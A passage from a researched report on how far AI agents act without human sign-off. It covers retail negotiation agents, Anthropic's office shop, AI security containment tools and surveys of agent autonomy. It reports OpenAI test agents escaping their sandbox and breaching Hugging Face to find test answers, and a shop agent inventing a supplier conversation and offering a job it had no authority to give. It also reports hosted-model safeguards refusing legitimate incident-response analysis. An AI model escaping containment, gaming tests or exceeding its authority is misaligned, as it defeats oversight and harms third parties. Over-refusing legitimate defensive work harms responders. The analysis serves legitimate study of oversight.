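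Suppliers nevertheless seem to like the process. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors in shorter* reports that about 75% preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, and Pactum puts the share at 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. Both figures could be too high if suppliers who walked away were less likely to answer the question. A supplier can also enjoy a quick negotiation that ends in a poor deal.

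More recent announcements report growth but no new results from Walmart. In June 2025, Pactum reported that the spending its agents handled had risen 489% and that it had more than 50 large customers. Procurement Magazine confirmed in July 2026 that Walmart still uses the agents at scale.

The closing rate and the average saving don't measure how often the agent negotiated badly. If the agent accepts a 2.5% discount from a supplier who would have given 4%, the buyer records a 2.5% saving and doesn't see the 1.5 percentage points it missed.

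### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic let an agent based on its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, built the set-up, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The agent chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, through the company's internal chat.

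The agent could not make payments, so a person checked each purchase. It set prices and discounts without sign-off, and these caused many of the shop's losses. Anthropic reports that after one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others ordered them too. The agent quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes that it later sold for less than it had paid.

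Employees also talked the agent into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. With 25% off for nearly everyone, an item the agent buys for $15 needs a list price of $20 to break even. The agent said it would eliminate discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube.

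Other mistakes lost the shop potential income. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, the agent only noted the request. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept the price after a customer objected. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Customers or Andon Labs noticed several of these problems, but telling the agent about them did not reliably fix them. On 31 March 2025 the agent referred to a restocking conversation with a person at Andon Labs who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it replied that it might look for another restocking service. By the next morning it claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. If the agent had been able to change contractors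 by itself, it could have dropped a supplier because of a conversation that never happened.

### What changed in the second version

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, for which Anthropic and Andon Labs changed several things at once. They moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and the agent could collect payment before ordering. They also instructed it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. That raised prices and lengthened waits but made its quotes more realistic.

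The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks and opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes, but it cannot separate their effects, and employees had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

The company also added a second agent as a manager, partly to curb the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one cost the shop the entire sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the manager. The manager was a poor check on the first agent because both used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

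An engineer asked the shop to lock in a price for a large onion delivery in January, and the manager agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, or $260. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the difference, and if it fell, the customer would. At a market price of $1, the shop would have owed $140. A 1958 US law bans such contracts in onions, but neither agent identified the problem. Another employee did, and the manager agent cancelled the plan. A spending limit probably would not have stopped the deal, because the amount was small and the problem was the type of contract.

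People also caught the agent exceeding its authority. After an employee reported shoplifting, the agent offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It withdrew the offer when a colleague pointed out that it was not allowed to hire anyone.

These employees knew they were dealing with an experiment, and many enjoyed trying to break it. Anthropic and Andon Labs extended the test to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that the agent again gave in quickly to manipulation there. Ordinary shoppers might not try as hard to manipulate an agent, but a supplier or customer who stood to gain thousands of pounds might try harder than the employees did.

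### Andon Labs' larger shops

Andon Labs next gave an agent a much larger budget to run Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that opened on 10 April 2026. The agent, called Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Its owners gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. Andon Labs said the agent could "do whatever it wanted" with the space, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

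Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a store where an AI agent handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while employees greet customers and fill the shelves. Within two weeks, the agent had bought too much of some products. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports a surplus of candles, and Shop! Association reports one of toilet seat covers. KTVU reports that the agent also made mistakes in the staff schedule. The agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

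The cost of the surplus is unclear. Candles keep, so the shop may recover most of the money if it can sell them gradually. The $100,000 budget limits the owners' total loss, but it would not block an order for several hundred candles. A limit on each product might, but a new shop has no sales history to base one on. Staff who unpack the boxes in a small boutique can see the surplus, while in a large warehouse it might go unnoticed until someone reviewed slow-moving stock.

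Andon Labs has since extended the approach to cafés. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Andon Labs says these businesses have no human decision-makers, though it has added protections for their human staff.

### Mistakes at large firms

No large firm appears to have published an account of an AI agent placing a wrong order or misrouting freight, though such mistakes almost certainly happen. If C.H. Robinson's agents had mishandled 0.5% of their first 3 million tasks, they would have made 15,000 errors. The company has not published the actual rate, which could be much higher or lower.

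The office shop cannot provide the missing rate because its customers set out to trick it, its model is now several versions old, and it sold snacks and novelties to a few offices. It does suggest some problems to look for in a larger business, such as invented facts, prices below cost and deals that break a law the agent has overlooked.

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran their shops to find failures and had good reason to publish them. A freight broker can settle a mistake privately with the customer, and publishing it would help competitors. Many mistakes also look like ordinary business problems. A truck may be late because the agent chose a bad route or because of traffic, and a product may sell slowly because the agent bought too much or because fashions changed.

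Pricing mistakes are harder to notice when they drive customers away. Suppose the right price for moving a load is $2,000. If a broker's agent quotes $2,400, the customer chooses another broker, and the first broker sees only a lost sale. If the agent quotes $1,600, the customer accepts, and the loss appears in the broker's accounts. A broker that reviews only completed shipments would therefore find the underpriced loads but not the overpriced ones, and could conclude that its agent's prices were too low even if the agent had made both mistakes equally often.

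## Security systems that contain attacks on their own

Some security products cut off a computer or lock an account as soon as they detect a likely intruder using it, and an analyst reviews the decision afterwards. Microsoft and the British company Darktrace sell such products and describe publicly how they work. According to reports on a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, language models helped to find the intruder, but people shut it out.

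### How Microsoft Defender contains an account

Microsoft Defender is a set of products that monitor an organisation's computers, accounts, email and cloud applications. Its automatic attack disruption function can contain an attack without human sign-off. According to Microsoft, the function combines signals into one incident, identifies the accounts and devices the attacker controls, and then acts against them.

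In the earlier case, someone opened a finance employee's account from Singapore. One part of Defender might detect the unfamiliar device, another the new forwarding rule, and a third the account opening hundreds of folders it has never used before. Each signal could be innocent, since she might have a new laptop, be forwarding her email while on holiday, or be preparing for an audit. Defender groups the signals into a single incident because they involve the same account at the same time, and together they are much harder to explain innocently.

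Defender must then reach a confidence threshold. Microsoft says it keeps confidence at 99% or higher for containment actions. It defines confidence as its detectors' precision, the share of alarms that are right, so at 99% about one containment in 100 would hit a harmless account or device. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode and releases them gradually. It bases the 99% on production data, but its description doesn't give the number of containments or mistakes, so outsiders can't use it to check the figure.

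A customer can exclude particular accounts, devices and network addresses from automatic action. A company might exclude the account that its payroll software uses, because disabling it on payday would stop everyone's wages. But the system would not automatically contain an intruder who took over that account. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken the protection.

The finance account is not exempt, so Defender acts. It can disable the account, which locks out the employee along with the intruder. A milder option is to leave the account active but restrict what it can reach on computers that run Defender. Defender can also block communication with a suspicious device, or isolate a compromised one from most of the network while keeping it connected to the security services. Device isolation, which Microsoft still labels a preview, expires after a set time.

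Finally, an analyst can reverse the action. Defender marks the incident with a yellow banner and lists each action in a central log. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the analyst can select the account and click to enable it, or release a device in the same way. Microsoft expects the analyst to finish the investigation first, so an employee whom Defender locked out by mistake may have to wait until someone establishes that nobody stole her password.

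Containing one account does not necessarily end an attack. In a case Microsoft describes, attackers tried to encrypt a company's devices about half an hour after their activity began. Microsoft's Defender software had already contained the account they were using, which protected the devices that ran Defender. Later that day the attackers tried again with other stolen accounts, and Defender blocked them again. Microsoft chose this case to promote the product, so it is evidence that automatic containment can work, but not of how often it does.

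In certain conditions, an attacker could also turn the function against legitimate accounts, according to a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reported in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

### Darktrace's two modes

Darktrace's software learns how a company's users and devices normally behave and looks for departures from that pattern. This can reveal an attack that matches no known example, but it can also flag harmless changes, such as an accountant opening different files in her first week in a new job.

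Darktrace's product can block a device's incoming or outgoing traffic, quarantine the device entirely, or send instructions to another company's firewall or security software. Customers can restrict it to certain times, devices or events. A hospital, for example, could let it quarantine office laptops at night but bar it from acting on the computers in an operating theatre.

Darktrace's product proposes an action and waits for approval in Human Confirmation mode, and acts without sign-off in fully autonomous mode. The company says many organisations start with confirmation and switch to autonomous mode within weeks. This is a seller's impression of its customers, and only a survey could show how common the switch is.

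An older account by Darktrace describes a customer that still required human confirmation before the software acted. The software detected a suspicious download and recommended blocking it, but the activity continued and the software recommended stronger action. Darktrace argues that autonomous mode would have stopped the download at once. It probably would have, but the account covers only one attack. A fair comparison would also count the harmless connections that the customer's analysts kept from being blocked by declining other recommendations.

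### Detectors and investigating agents

Microsoft's attack disruption is closer to a scoring model than to an AI agent. It uses some small language models, alongside decision trees, neural networks and models that trace links between accounts and devices. These components evaluate signals, but the system follows a fixed sequence of combining signals, identifying assets and acting.

A language-model agent that investigates alerts chooses its own steps. After the sign-in from Singapore, it might check the employee's calendar, find a business trip and close the case, or it might check her mailbox first and find the forwarding rule. This flexibility helps with alerts that need context, but it makes the agent's error rate harder to establish, because tests have to cover the steps it may take as well as its verdict. An organisation can also have an agent investigate and use a fixed rule to determine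 which verdicts lead to containment.

### Why rare attacks demand very few false positives

A detector can catch nearly every attack and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, so that 100,000 events include 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless events. A detector that catches 99% of attacks raises 99 correct alarms. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also raises 999 false alarms, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

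The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm. If *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
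| 0.001% | 99 | 1 | 99% |

To reach the 99% precision that Microsoft claims, a detector in this example could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless event in 100,000. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only 1 event in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would fall to about 91%. A customer that intruders rarely target may therefore see lower precision than the average across all of Microsoft's customers.

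Combining signals into a single incident is one way to achieve such low false-alarm rates. If two independent signals each appear in 1% of harmless cases, both appear in 0.01% of them. Requiring both would raise precision from 9% to about 91%, but would catch 98% of attacks instead of 99%. In practice the improvement is smaller because the signals often share a cause. For example, an employee who travels with a new laptop triggers both the unfamiliar-location and unfamiliar-device signals.

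How much precision a company needs depends on what a mistaken action costs. Suppose that stopping an attack early saves £100,000, while locking out an employee by mistake costs £500 in lost work. By the break-even calculation used earlier for loans, a lockout is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.5% chance of being right (500 / 100,500). Wrongly isolating a warehouse server might cost £20,000, which raises the break-even point to about 17%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time would justify locking out the employee but not isolating the server.

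That calculation covers one alarm at a time, and the number of events can change the answer. If each employee generated 100 events a day, a 1% false-positive rate would lock each one out about once a day. Staff would soon demand that the company turn the system off, which would leave it with no automatic protection.

### How fast intruders spread

The case for acting without sign-off depends on how little time defenders have. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

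Suppose an alert waits 15 minutes for an analyst, who then needs 20 minutes to investigate. In 2024, intruders took an average of 48 minutes to spread, so she would have had 13 minutes to spare. In 2025, the average was 29 minutes, so she would have been six minutes late. If an intruder spread in 27 seconds, no analyst could approve a useful response in time. Intruders can also do damage before they spread. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry.

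CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it benefits when customers worry about speed. Its average breakout time also covers only intrusions in which the attacker moved to a second system. Even so, a defence that needs a person's approval is too slow for the fastest attacks unless someone is already watching the screen.

An organisation could let the system restrict an account for 15 minutes while an analyst investigates, and require the analyst's approval for anything longer. A mistaken restriction would then only briefly interrupt the employee's work, and an intruder would lose most of their head start on the analyst.

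### The defence at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach on its own, before OpenAI contacted it.

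Language models helped detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses them to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. Several of these signals together revealed the intrusion. This is the clearest first-hand account of language models doing such work in a real attack, although Hugging Face has a commercial interest in AI and judged its own performance.

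The alarm did not come early in the intrusion, which Hugging Face later reconstructed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). noze's summary of that report, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), dates the agents' first action to 9 July and their last to 13 July at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut network access. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

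Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that nothing combined them in time and that the alerts did not get the priority they deserved. According to Hugging Face's first disclosure, combining the signals led to the discovery, so the system most likely connected them late. Automatic containment would probably not have helped before then, because signals that the system ranked as minor would not have passed a strict confidence threshold.

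Much of the activity took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The responder still decides whether to contain the attack.

The responders closed the weakness that had let the agents in, removed their access and rebuilt the affected machines. They replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It published its first account on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action.

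The team ran its own language-model agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the attacking agents had done. The team's agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the attackers' actions had failed. A person reading the full log would therefore have spent most of that time on failed actions.

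*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) repeats the finding that the agents reached some records of searches and five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the tests. They did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, 12 days before the attack began. On-call staff investigated the alert, but they chose not to contain the agents and let the test continue. Stopping the test that day might have prevented the intrusion, though OpenAI could have restarted it later with the same weaknesses in place.

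OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and stopped the active tests shortly after investigating it. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. That day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of the credentials, which supports its claim that it contained the breach on its own.

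OpenAI needed longer to shut down the models themselves because it first had to find every copy, whereas a security team that isolates a single laptop knows exactly what it has contained. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but it then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### When Defender removed valid certificates

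On 30 April 2026, an update to Microsoft Defender began to identify two legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware. A root certificate is a file that tells a computer which issuer of digital certificates to trust. DigiCert is a large issuer, and Windows relies on these two files to check that websites and programs are genuine. Notebookcheck reports that the files are present on virtually every Windows system and that Defender removed them from computers worldwide. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed them in some cases, so the number of computers affected is uncertain.

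*Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government response team, warned that Defender's removal of the certificates could disrupt secure connections and checks on signed software. IT teams also had to work out whether they faced a real intrusion.

The cause was an overly broad detection rule. In *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), DigiCert says Microsoft confirmed an error in its detection logic. According to Notebookcheck, quoted by a moderator on Microsoft's support forum (Microsoft, 2026), criminals had signed malware with compromised DigiCert certificates, and the rule Microsoft rushed out to catch it also matched the legitimate root certificates. DigiCert treats its improper issuance of a limited number of certificates in April as a separate event.

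Microsoft took about three days to repair the rule. On 3 May, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a new update no longer triggered the alert and that Defender was restoring the two certificates from quarantine, where it keeps files it has removed. Users only had to install the update. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026) reports that some users had already reinstalled their operating systems because they believed their computers were infected.

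AI does not appear to have been involved, since Defender matched the certificates by their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, as a fixed rule would. The 99% figure is for attack disruption, a separate function, so the error has little bearing on it. But the error does show a weakness in such averages, because a single faulty rule can affect a great many computers within a few days while barely changing the average precision of all the rules over a year.

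### When AI safeguards blocked the responders

The Hugging Face team encountered a different kind of wrongful block during its investigation. It first sent the attack logs to language models hosted by other companies, whose safeguards blocked many of the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Analysing an attack requires submitting the attacker's commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder doing this from an attacker seeking help with the same commands.

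AI was clearly involved, since the safeguards protect language models from misuse, but the published accounts do not establish whether the models or a separate filter refused the material. This is documented for only one team in one incident, though any responder who submitted similar material could have met the same refusal.

Nobody lifted the block in time to help, so the team installed on its own computers GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face has not said how many hours the change took. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one, though a small firm may not have the hardware to run one.

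Providers of hosted models could reduce these refusals by relaxing the safeguards, but an attacker can also claim to be a responder. Their requests are often worded the same, so a better filter would not be enough. Providers would have to verify security teams in advance and give them different access. Hugging Face reported the problem to the providers and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

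## Surveys and usage records on how much agents decide alone

Surveys consistently find that many more organisations use AI agents than let them act without sign-off. The gap varies with the question asked, because few researchers ask directly whether a person approves each action. None of the surveys below measures what share of an organisation's decisions takes effect without approval. Most count firms or people, while Anthropic has counted individual agent actions.

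### Security teams

Vectra AI cites a 2026 survey in which 57% of teams using AI in the security operations center (SOC) require human review of every verdict and "only 30% auto-execute even low-risk actions." The figures come from *State of AI in the SOC 2026* by Kohgadai (2026), marketing director of Prophet Security, which sells an AI product for SOCs. Kohgadai reports that the research firm ViB surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners. Only 40% of them ran AI in their SOC, so both percentages describe about 100 teams. Even if the sample were random, the 30% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

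The 57% and the 30% answer different questions. The first was about how teams check the AI's verdicts, and respondents could evidently choose several answers, since the shares add up to 153%. The second was about what the AI may do:

| What the AI may do | Share of teams using AI |
|---|---|
| Read and sort alerts only | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions by itself | 30% |
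| Carry out medium-risk actions by itself as well | 13% |

These shares add up to 100%, so no team is counted in both of the last two rows. The two rows combined show that 43% of teams using AI let it carry out at least low-risk actions on its own, or about 17% of all 250 respondents. Vectra AI's "only 30%" leaves out the teams that let AI do the most on its own. No respondent gave the AI full autonomy without supervision.

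The 57% refers to review before a case is closed, so a team can review every verdict and still allow unreviewed actions. For example, the system might isolate a laptop at 9.21, before an analyst confirms the verdict at 10.00 and closes the case. Closing an alert as harmless is also a decision, and teams that don't review every verdict may let the AI make it alone. But the average organisation in the survey never investigates about 28% of its alerts, so some of the alerts the AI closes might otherwise never have been investigated.

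In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 67% of security professionals said they used agentic AI, but only 14% let AI take some corrective actions independently. Another 70% required human approval, and 13% allowed only recommendations. The 14% is close to the 17% in Prophet's survey, although the questions differed. Darktrace also says many of its customers switch to autonomous mode within weeks, which might suggest a higher share, but its customers may differ from the people it surveyed.

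Answers also vary with the respondent's job. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers (CISOs) said their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their systems are. The two groups may also work for different kinds of organisation.

Vectra AI, relying on a single trade article, reports that the SANS Institute's latest survey covered 444 practitioners and 69 CISOs and found that 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a summary by one of the survey's sponsors, also reports that adoption has run ahead of integration. Neither account gives a figure for actions taken without approval, and the 36% can't be used as one, because a defined workflow may well end with an analyst's approval.

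Security leaders' confidence in AI can far exceed their use of it. Sapio Research surveyed more than 450 CISOs and SOC leaders for Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026). Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) reports that 95% were confident in AI for remediation, which means repairing a compromised system, but only 37% used it for that. Some of the 37% may still approve each repair.

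### British financial firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers 196 firms. Of these, 105 answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents. Firms could have agents of several kinds:

- 80% used agents to support decisions.
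- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The share of firms whose agents take at least some actions without review is probably closer to 46% than to 2%, since an agent that acts within predefined rules presumably doesn't need approval each time. Many of these actions may be minor, such as updating a record. At most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) describes most of the agents as recommending actions, while people decide and carry them out.

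These figures are about agents, so they leave out most loans that a scoring model approves automatically. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered AI of all kinds. The 118 firms in it reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. A use case is one application of AI, such as detecting card fraud. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is often used in scoring models, was the most common technique, with 32% of use cases. Transformers, the family that includes today's language models, accounted for 10%.

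The 2% in 2024 is a share of use cases and the 2% in 2026 is a share of firms, so the two figures do not show that autonomy stayed the same. If 100 firms had 20 use cases each and 2% of the 2,000 were fully autonomous, those 40 use cases could belong to 40 firms or to just two. The Stack's headline, *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, turned the 2024 share of use cases into a claim about banks. The survey did not establish how many banks had such models, and more than half of the respondents were not UK banks.

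Other changes make it hard to identify a trend. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and questions changed between the two surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector. Counting each firm once also hides differences in size. Lewis Silkin reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all AI systems in the 2026 survey and 62% of those the firms considered most important.

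A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found more autonomy than the regulators did, but how much more depends on what counts as autonomy. According to CIO Dive, 62% of financial firms in the survey had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, which works out at 58% of all the firms. CIO Dive doesn't define autonomy. If it includes acting within predefined rules, the regulators' comparable figure is 46% rather than 2%.

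### Supply chains and large companies

The consultancy Deloitte writes in an article that more than half of supply-chain executives deploy AI agents "to automate workflows". The figure comes from an April 2025 report by IBM, which sells supply-chain agents, and was about a year old when Deloitte repeated it. The wording does not establish that the agents act without approval, because it covers both an agent that drafts an order for a planner to send and one that sends the order itself.

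For McKinsey's latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people whether their organisations were scaling agents, a stricter test of adoption than experimenting with or piloting them. Among companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%.

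The shares are much lower for any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the highest shares of respondents scaling agents were 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Manufacturing had the lowest share, at 3%, so the figure for supply-chain management must be between 3% and 10%. This is far below IBM's "more than half", partly because scaling agents takes more than deploying them and partly because McKinsey also surveyed people outside supply chains.

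McKinsey's figures do not measure the decisions agents make without human review. Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", so a company could use them widely and still require human approval before every purchase.

In *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Smaller shares let agents initiate financial transactions (21%) or sign and execute contracts (19%). An agent that signs a contract has probably bound the company, but an employee may still need to release a payment that an agent initiates.

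EY also found that 99% of organisations had experienced an agent problem or near miss in the past year. That figure includes wrong actions that were blocked in time, and EY did not measure severity. A more useful figure is that, among organisations that reported a wrong action by an agent and lacked what EY considers a full set of controls, 62% stopped every such action before it took effect. The other 38% presumably let at least one through.

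### Anthropic's records of agents at work

Surveys depend on what people know about their organisations and are willing to say. Anthropic can observe some of what agents do, because its customers' software sends requests to its models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool. Claude then judged how risky each call was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved.

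About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. In the sample, 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These percentages do not measure how many of those irreversible actions a person approved.

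The 73% includes human involvement looser than sign-off. Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound because, when it checked the method, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The remaining 27% is also uncertain, because a customer's own software may hold an action for review after the model requests it, and Anthropic would not see that.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. If a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it, they interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

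Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening, though the actions are still unreviewed. The company argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that argument. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test, so close monitoring may work less well in other fields.

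People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also take on more of the complex tasks.

The records contain little about loans, shipments or account lockouts. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, while finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Some calls may have been tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether a cryptocurrency trade that an agent ordered really took place. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic later examined about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but these came only from Claude Code.

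### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | Who or what it counts | Use of AI or agents | Closest figure for acting without sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai | 250 security leaders and practitioners | 40% run AI in the SOC | 17% allow at least low-risk actions |
| Darktrace | Security professionals | 67% use agentic AI | 14% allow some corrective actions |
| DIGIT | 105 British financial firms | 80% have agents | 46% allow actions within set rules; 2% allow broad autonomy |
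| EY | 1,754 business and government leaders | 83% use agents for low-risk internal tasks | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents from large companies | 40% are scaling agents | None |
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls | All involve an agent | 27% show no human involvement |

A count of firms includes a company if even one of its agents acts alone, however rarely. A count of actions gives the most weight to agents that take many small steps. If an agent reads 99 invoices without asking and then needs approval to pay one, only 1% of its actions have sign-off, but that 1% is the only action that moves money. If a person instead approved the 99 readings but not the payment, 99% of the actions would have sign-off even though the agent moved the money alone.

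Definitions of the product also vary. Vectra AI reports that the research firm Gartner put the market penetration of "AI SOC Agents" at 1% to 5% in June 2026, while 40% of Prophet's respondents ran AI in their security operations center (SOC). Gartner uses its term only for products that act autonomously and puts assistants that only help an analyst in a separate category.

Companies that sell AI products or advice paid for many of these surveys. They can use a high figure to suggest that a buyer is falling behind, or a low one to suggest that customers need a more trustworthy product. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance argues that having people monitor and act on every alert "is no longer workable at scale", an argument that vendors also make for autonomous tools. The Bank of England and the FCA have no product to sell, but firms may be reluctant to tell their regulators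 that an agent acts with little supervision.

Forecasts add to the confusion when people repeat them as descriptions of current practice. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 76% of 300 banking leaders expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI to banks, carried out the survey with FT Longitude. Only 41% of the banks said they used agentic AI now, and that figure doesn't show whether their agents decide anything alone.

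Deloitte quotes a Gartner forecast that by 2030 half of cross-functional supply-chain software will use agents to carry out decisions autonomously. This forecast is about what products will include, and companies can buy them and leave the function switched off. Vectra AI traces another forecast, that agents will triage 80% of security operations center (SOC) alerts by 2028, to a single trade outlet and could not find it in any public material from the firm that supposedly made it. Triage means sorting alerts by urgency, so even if the forecast came true, people could still approve every action to contain a threat.

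Survey respondents can also be wrong about what their own organisations will do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about half as many reported a reduction a year later.

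## Field and laboratory studies of human review

A person's sign-off improves a system's decisions only if that person corrects more mistakes than they add. To test this directly, researchers can let a system decide some cases alone, let a person change its decisions in similar cases, and compare the results. Few studies do this. More often, they compare a system with an unaided person, or an unaided person with one who has a system's help. Most of the systems studied are scoring models and other statistical tools that predate language-model agents.

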